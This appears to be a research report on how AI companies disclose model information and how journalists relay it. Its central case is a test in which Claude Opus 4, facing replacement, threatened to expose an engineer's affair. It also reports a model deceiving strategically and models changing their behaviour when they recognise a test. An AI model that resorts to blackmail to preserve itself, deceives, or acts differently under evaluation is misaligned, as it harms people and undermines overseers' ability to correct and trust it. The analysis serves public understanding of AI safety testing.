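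The audit also records METR's time horizon, which is roughly how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model can complete half the time. METR had measured 26 systems, all closed. Only seven of the 62 had both a time horizon and a compute estimate, too few to show how much a model's ability to do long tasks improves with extra compute. The results came from few sources, with METR supplying 52 of the 71 that Costa counted.

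These figures measure company disclosure only indirectly, because Costa took most of the compute values from Epoch AI and Our World in Data, which include estimates by outsiders, such as the one for GPT-4. The companies behind the closed systems may therefore have disclosed even less than the audit suggests. Costa also chose systems partly because they had the records he needed, so the sample can't represent every release.

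Downloadable weights let anyone count a model's parameters, which helps outsiders estimate compute, but the weights don't reveal the training data. In August 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

### Bias, emissions and labour

Companies also say little about effects on society unrelated to weapons or hacking. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored 186 reports that developers published with their models and 183 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It scored each source on seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data. A source received 0 on a topic if it reported nothing, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for results with little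 explanation and 3 for results explained well enough for readers to understand.

Developers' own reports averaged 0.72, and outside studies averaged 2.62. Part of the gap comes from the method. The researchers found outside studies by searching for each topic, so a paper about bias nearly always had detailed results on bias, while a developer's report received a 0 for every topic it skipped. The developers' low score is still informative, because outsiders can test a model for bias but can't measure the electricity used to train it.

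Some developers now report less on certain topics than they once did. Meta scored 3 for reporting on bias in its first two Llama models and 1 for Llama 4. Google scored 3 for reporting the environmental costs of a 2021 model and 0 for Gemini 2.5. The overall trend is less steady. The average score for new models rose from 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.66 in the third, but the later group had only 11 models.

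The researchers also interviewed a small number of developers anonymously. One, at a commercial company, said firms report nothing about their environmental impact because they “don’t want to make themselves look bad.” Another said companies often ran such tests only when the results helped sell the product or directly affected the business, or when regulators required them. This could explain why companies so often leave out information that customers don’t ask for.

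### Longer documents that are hard to compare

By 2026 the leading companies were publishing much more text, but Campsie and colleagues found that this had not made the models easier to compare. They had tried to fit the most useful findings from their 22 model and system cards onto a summary card for each model, similar to a Pokémon card.

Results were hard to compare partly because companies chose different tests. Some cards had dozens of numerical results and others only a handful, and many tests were used by only one company. A company may have a good reason to invent a test, since older ones may miss a new danger, but readers then can't compare the result with a competitor's. Even when two companies used the same benchmark, they might have run different parts of it or used different settings.

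Scores on the virology test can be misleading to compare, even within one company. OpenAI reported 59% for o3 in 2025 and 55.8% for GPT-6 Astra in 2026, so a reader with both cards could conclude that its models had become worse at virology. But Astra almost certainly took the harder version of the test, because the expert average in OpenAI's card comes from that version. The fair comparison is with o3's 44% on that version. One sentence in the later card, giving the test format and o3's score on it, would have prevented this mistake.

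The best models now score close to the maximum on older benchmarks, so small differences mean little. Harder replacements separate the models again, but the new scores can't be compared with those from earlier releases. Campsie and colleagues also point out that models sometimes recognise a test and change their behaviour, so even identical tests may not show how two models would compare in ordinary use.

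### What a count misses

A yes-or-no count shows whether a company published information but not whether the information was sound. OpenAI earned the index's point for reporting o3's capabilities, and Meta earned it for Llama 4's, although Llama 4's best-known score came from a version the public couldn't download. A count also doesn't measure emphasis. In Anthropic's card for Fable 5, for example, the Norwegian centre CAISS found worse safety results beneath a reassuring summary. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that they, too, checked only whether reports covered a topic, not how good the tests were.

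Giving every item equal weight causes another problem. OpenAI scored three points higher than DeepSeek, even though DeepSeek had released its model and published the model's size, the amount of training text and the GPU-hours used. OpenAI made up the difference with points for matters such as monitoring after release and safeguards for customers. These are worth knowing about, but a researcher trying to estimate training compute would find the model's size and the amount of training text more useful. DeepSeek didn't receive the point for disclosing compute, although anyone can calculate most of R1's training compute from the figures for V3.

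A company can also earn some points without disclosing the information they cover. Wan and colleagues award the point if the company says it doesn't have the information and names the supplier that does, and they generally do the same if a contract forbids disclosure. This is fair to a company that rents its computers and can't measure their electricity use, but the public still doesn't learn how much electricity the model took.

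The index favours companies that answer the questionnaire. The seven that answered averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for the six that didn't. Some of this gap probably reflects real openness, since a secretive company is less likely to take part. Wan and colleagues tested this with six indicators that depend on public material, such as a change log or downloadable weights. Companies that answered averaged 4.6 of these six points and the others 3.5, a much smaller lead than on the full index. Anthropic didn't submit a report, though it responded to its draft scores, and it still finished ahead of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon, which all submitted one.

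Companies earn points for answering Stanford's questions, and the public learns something new because Stanford publishes the answers. But a high score doesn't mean that the company's own system card is informative. Other counts also depend on which documents the scorer checks. Xu and colleagues found nothing on the subject in the carbon emissions field of any of the 26 model cards they studied, but some of the technical papers on the same models covered it.

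Different lists of questions can even reverse a ranking. Reuel and colleagues gave Meta an average of 1.18 and Anthropic 0.51, whereas Anthropic was 15 points ahead on the Stanford index. This is partly because Reuel and colleagues averaged several years of models, including Meta's early ones, which were more thoroughly documented. Environmental costs were also one of only seven topics in their average, and Meta scored 2.75 on that topic while Anthropic scored 0.

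The scores differ most for xAI, which received 14 out of 100 on the Stanford index and about 80% in *AI Transparency Atlas*, published the same month. The two studies examined different models, and the Atlas gives 45% of its weight to safety tests and serious risks, and only 5% to hardware, software and energy use. The Atlas also had three AI models read search results and vote on whether each topic was covered in detail, mentioned or absent. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3. Wan and colleagues had also tried an AI agent, which found useful documents that people had missed but also returned material that only looked relevant. Telling the two apart often took a specialist.

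## How journalists and commentators relay company claims

Most people hear about a new model from the news rather than from its model card, so what they know depends on which details journalists take from the company's documents. Several studies have counted the topics and sources in AI news, but the best evidence on how closely news follows an announcement comes from health reporting, where researchers compared stories with the press releases and papers behind them.

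### Who supplies the news about AI

In 2018 the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre in Oxford, studied eight months of AI reporting in six British news outlets. Brennen and Nielsen concluded in *An Industry-Led Debate* that journalists often amplified companies' self-interested claims about what AI could do. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen reports that 33% of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Nielsen adds that researchers in Canada found very few critical voices in the established media, and that a review of 30 studies found largely positive coverage.

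Companies were still the main sources six years later, at least in one newspaper. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, examined New York Times articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. Only 3.5% of the people mentioned were from civil society organisations. Barakat also noticed that the newspaper called company employees "AI experts" but a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". The sample is small, and some articles covered technology companies' own affairs, such as a lawsuit, so reporters would naturally quote the companies.

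More recent studies have looked mainly at topics and tone. Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026), in *Covering AI in Danish business*, read 1,189 Danish articles from 2025 and kept the 498 that linked AI to a Danish company. They rated 47% as positive, 32% as neutral and 21% as negative, based on the headline and subheading. The largest group, a third of the articles, was about companies' strategy and positioning. The researchers, all trained journalists, urged their colleagues to quote more kinds of sources and to investigate whether AI delivers what companies promise. Their sample covers firms that use AI, so it offers little evidence of how reporters handle a new model from OpenAI or Google.

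The media-monitoring firm Carma analysed 12,000 articles from 2025 in 37 markets. Its report, *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, found that OpenAI received 22% of all coverage of AI companies and Anthropic 4%. A misleading detail in an OpenAI launch post will therefore probably reach far more people than one in an Anthropic post.

*The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that North American journalists emphasise caution about AI more than journalists elsewhere do, largely because North American news is more negative in general. But negative coverage isn't necessarily independent of the companies. Many reporters wrote alarming articles about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 entirely from the company's own document.

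These studies counted topics, sources and tone. They don't give a figure for how often journalists checked a company's claim before publishing it.

### What happens to a press release

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues traced health claims from journal papers to the news. They collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the peer-reviewed papers and 668 news stories. They checked whether the press releases and news stories went further than the papers in advising readers, claiming cause and effect, or drawing conclusions about people from research on animals or cells.

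| Kind of exaggeration | Releases that contained it | Stories that contained it when the release did | Stories that contained it when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

When a press release exaggerated a claim about cause and effect, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when the release had not, which makes the odds of exaggeration about 20 times as high. This doesn't prove that the releases were to blame, since an exciting result might tempt a press officer and a journalist separately. But journalists added much less exaggeration of their own than people often assume. Exaggerated releases got no clear advantage in coverage.

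Two years later, the group added 534 releases from leading journals and looked at caveats. In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) found that only about one release in seven had a caveat. Journalists qualified a claim about cause and effect in 46% of stories when the release had done so, and in 10% when it hadn't. Releases with caveats were at least as likely to get into the news as those without.

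Adams, Challenger and colleagues then ran a randomised trial, reported in *Claims of causality in health news* (2019). Nine British press offices sent them 312 health releases just before publication. For each release, the researchers suggested one of four randomly chosen changes: wording that matched the strength of the evidence, a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect, both, or just a harmless synonym. The press offices could refuse the changes. The researchers then found 2,257 news stories based on the releases.

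The effects were small. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories when the researchers had suggested better wording and in 52% when they hadn't. A statement about causality appeared in 15% of stories when they had suggested one and in 10% when they hadn't, a gap that could be due to chance. The trial was a weak test because press offices rejected 45 of the 111 statements the researchers proposed, and many other releases were already cautious.

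Adams and colleagues also compared the releases by their final content. When a release included a statement about causality, 20% of stories did too, and none did when the release lacked one. This is only a correlation, because the press offices had chosen which suggestions to accept. The trial counted only statements about whether the evidence could show a cause, which may explain why its figure is lower than the 46% in the 2016 study. Neither study found that caveats reduced coverage.

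Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) reported in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* that press releases overstated causes less often after researchers studied the problem. Press officers may have taken notice of that research.

### How far this applies to AI companies

An AI company's launch post works much like a press release, and its system card or technical report is the closest equivalent to the scientific paper. If journalists treat launch posts the way health reporters treat press releases, they will seldom mention a caveat that the post omits and will often drop one that it includes. Coverage of earlier models fits both predictions. OpenAI named no comparison group for GPT-4's bar exam percentile, so reporters had no caveat to pass on. DeepSeek put a caveat within a few lines of its $5.6 million training cost, but many reporters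 still left it out.

The comparison has limits. Sumner and colleagues used peer-reviewed papers as their baseline, but an AI company usually writes both documents, so a story can match the system card and still mislead. Universities want attention for their research, while an AI company also has a product to sell and sometimes investors to impress. A missing test setting, such as the number of attempts, also isn't quite the same as a missing warning about cause and effect.

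The finding that caveats don't reduce coverage probably applies even more strongly to large AI companies. Hundreds of health studies compete for space in the news every week, but journalists will report a new flagship model from OpenAI whether or not the launch post has a caveat. The company may still fear that a caveat would make the coverage less enthusiastic, which the research behind the finding didn't measure.

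### The blackmail test

Journalists don't always start from the launch post, and their omissions don't always favour the company. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it published a 120-page system card with several unflattering results. On page 27, Anthropic described a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The testers gave it emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. They also told it to consider how its actions would affect its goals in the long term.

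The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing the model's values, and more often when they implied that the new system had different values. Anthropic said that the model strongly preferred ethical methods, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. To provoke blackmail, the testers had left it no options except to blackmail the engineer or accept replacement.

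The 84% applies only to a situation that the testers built for the purpose, so it and Anthropic's statement elsewhere in the card that such extreme actions were “rare and difficult to elicit” can both be true. If one in every million tasks a model receives resembled that situation, the model would attempt blackmail less than once in a million tasks. Nobody knows the true proportion, and the test wasn't designed to measure it.

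Anthropic's own account omitted the number of runs and gave earlier models' blackmail rate only as “a noticeable fraction of episodes.” So journalists could report that Opus 4 chose blackmail more often than its predecessors, but not how much more often.

The headlines dropped most of the conditions. Neither BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* nor Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* mentioned a test. The full headline of PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* included the 84% figure, but its only hint of a test was the technical word "rollouts", meaning runs. Entrepreneur's *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You* (Shibu, 2025) made the reader the victim. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) was the most accurate of the five because it described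 an ability, which is what the test had shown.

In the articles themselves, all of these outlets and Fortune (2025) made clear that the blackmail had happened in a test or a fictional scenario, but they differed over the other details.

| Article | How often it happened | The instruction about long-term consequences | Only two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | “On multiple occasions” | Missing | Missing |
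| BBC | “Often” | Included | Included |
| Fortune | In “most” scenarios | Included | Included |
| Fox Business | 84% | Included | Included |
| Shibu | 84% | Missing | Included |
| PC Gamer | 84% | Included | Missing |

Only Fox Business kept all three details. Omitting the two-option design probably misled readers most, because without it the model seems to have chosen blackmail over milder responses. Axios reported that the model had begun with “less drastic efforts”, which suggests gradual escalation rather than a choice between two options.

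The same article could report some results more carefully than others. Fox Business also quoted the evaluator Apollo Research as finding that Opus 4 “engages in strategic deception more than any other frontier model” it had studied. Axios and Fortune explained that Apollo had tested an early version, but Fox Business did not. PC Gamer put the same finding in its headline, but further down it quoted Anthropic's explanation that the problem was specific to that version and that nobody had repeated the tests on the final model.

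Anthropic is partly responsible, along with the press, for the fame of the blackmail result. In March 2026, Simon Willison posted a remark that a member of the company's alignment team had made to the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus. The team member said the point of the blackmail exercise was to have results “visceral enough to land with people”, meaning policymakers (Willison, 2026). This unnamed employee may not speak for everyone who worked on the test. But if the aim was a story vivid enough for policymakers to remember, it was bound to attract press coverage too.

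### A second round of headlines

A year later, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) attributed the blackmail largely to gaps in the model's safety training. Nearly all of that training was ordinary chat, without the tools that let a model act for itself. The researchers suggested that the model, in an unfamiliar situation, fell back on expectations from its original training text, and that it had most likely learned from science fiction how an AI behaves when someone tries to shut it down.

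Headlines about why Claude learned to blackmail mentioned science fiction but left out the gaps in Anthropic's safety training. Examples include The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) and Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). The stories were part of the explanation. Training a model on documents about how Claude should behave and on fiction about well-behaved AI reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. But leaving out the training gaps makes the fault sound like the internet's rather than Anthropic's.

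Anthropic may have introduced the simplification itself. Ars Technica notes that the company issued a blog post for the public and a social media thread alongside the technical article, and quotes it tracing the behaviour to “internet text that portrays AI as evil”. If the shorter versions put the stories first, reporters were following the company's emphasis, much as health reporters follow a press release.

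### Deadlines and long documents

Axios and Entrepreneur published their blackmail stories the day after the release. The system card takes four hours to read at two minutes a page, and a reporter also has to interview people and write. Sumner and colleagues' research assistants needed three to four hours to compare one health paper with its press release and news stories, and most of those papers were presumably far shorter than a system card.

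Companies give some journalists access before a launch. Sharon Goldman, then at Fortune, interviewed an Anthropic product manager before the Opus 4 launch. Early access often comes with an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time. An embargo can allow more careful reading if the company also shares the long technical report early. But it also lets competing outlets publish at the same moment, so a reporter who takes another day to check a claim will publish after them.

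Newsrooms have few people to spare for this work. In a survey reported by the public relations software firm Cision, nearly 1,900 journalists in 19 markets described smaller teams and overloaded inboxes (Abramo, 2026, *Journalists using AI to save time but don’t want AI-generated pitches*). Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening* cites media critics and researchers who think company announcements and pressure for speed heavily shape AI news. Warzel, one of its interviewees, wants reporters to focus on what AI can do now, though he finds this harder when technology companies always talk about what comes next.

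Reporters found the blackmail result within a day, though it was deep in a long document. It was easy to spot and explain because it had a villain, a victim and a secret. Launch-day stories missed the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5, though it was much nearer the front, on page 13 of the system card.

### Specialist readers

A few people read these documents closely and publish what they find, usually on their own blogs or newsletters. In *Claude 4 You*, Zvi Mowshowitz described the blackmail test as a “carefully constructed scenario” that left the model “with no other options”, so his readers learned of the condition that Axios and PC Gamer had left out. Willison quoted Anthropic's description of the set-up, including the instruction and the 84% figure. He told his readers that the problem wasn't unique to Anthropic's models when the company later tested 16 models in similar scenarios.

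Nathan Lambert wrote of this group, in a passage Goldman quotes, "We are a minority in the world." He argued that people like him need detailed information to keep track of the technology and prevent unintended harm. Specialists can also influence wider news coverage, as Lambert did with Llama 4's leaderboard score.

These commentators have limits too. They write mostly for readers who already know the field, and they choose what interests them, so a flaw that affects benefit claimants may get less attention than one that affects programmers. They also have their own commitments. Lambert builds open models, so he has a stake in rules that favour them, and Mowshowitz worries a great deal about catastrophe. They make mistakes, as Mowshowitz did with METR's range for Anthropic's speed-up. Most importantly, they depend on the same documents as everyone else, so they can notice that a company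 hasn't given the number of runs but can't supply it.

A better document for the public might reduce the need for journalists and commentators to interpret company claims. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, argue that no single report can serve investors, governments, campaigners and researchers. They point out that benchmark scores may help researchers or customers but are unlikely to mean much to policymakers. They would borrow a test from financial reporting, which treats information as material if omitting it could reasonably be expected to influence a reader's decision. By that test, a short public account of the blackmail result would have to include the two-option design. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which publishes recommendations on what companies should disclose, and it is one of Allison-Hope's clients.

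### What journalists say about the problem

*When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025), published five days after Opus 4 launched, criticised the coverage of the model. Goldman praised Anthropic for publishing the result and worried that the backlash would lead other companies to keep quiet. She wanted companies to disclose more and the media to stop turning every safety problem into a “salacious headline about AI gone rogue”. She wrote that nobody yet seemed to have worked out how to combine openness with context.

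Mowshowitz's post includes a similar argument from David Manheim. If only one car company counted the people its cars killed or injured, Manheim wrote, it would look monstrously unsafe, though it would also have the clearest incentive to improve. Readers who compared Opus 4 with a rival whose maker had published no such test could easily have misjudged which was safer.

Even a reporter who understands this may not control the headline. Adams and colleagues note that it is normally written by a sub-editor, who is one step further from the source. A year after her complaint, Goldman's own article about Fable 5 ran under a headline with the words "secret sabotage".

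Journalists have also exposed omissions themselves. In 2025, Fortune, TechCrunch and TIME reported that safety documents were late or missing. Reporters can do this without special technical knowledge by checking whether a company has published what it promised. Missing test settings are harder to notice, and in o3's case journalists had to wait for outside testers' results.

### What the public takes away

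News coverage affects public opinion. *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* cites more than 500 studies in which the subjects that news outlets covered became important to the public, to varying degrees. It also cites surveys and experiments in which the way a story presented an issue changed people's attitudes, and a review that found such effects outlast the first reading. Most of this research is about news in general, so it doesn't show how much any AI story has changed people's minds.

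Small differences in wording can also matter. Adams and colleagues designed their trial using earlier work on which phrases readers tell apart. In that work, readers treated "causes" and "can cause" as similarly strong, but took "may cause" and "is associated with" as weaker. If the same is true of AI news, many readers may have taken Axios' careful phrase "shows ability to" to mean much the same as "will".

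Surveys of opinion about AI don't necessarily measure understanding. Vestergaard and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters Institute survey of 12,000 people in six countries, in which 39% said that journalists' use of AI makes their work less credible. That finding is useful to editors, but it doesn't show whether people know that a company chose the test conditions or that a famous score came from a version of the model they can't use.

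None of the studies described here isolates how a missing detail affects what readers believe, but a fairly cheap experiment could. Researchers could show two randomly chosen groups the same article about Opus 4, but include the two-option design in only one group's version. They could then ask everyone how likely the model is to blackmail an ordinary user, and ask again a month later to see whether any difference had lasted. If both groups gave the same answers, the omission would have mattered less to public understanding than critics of the coverage think.
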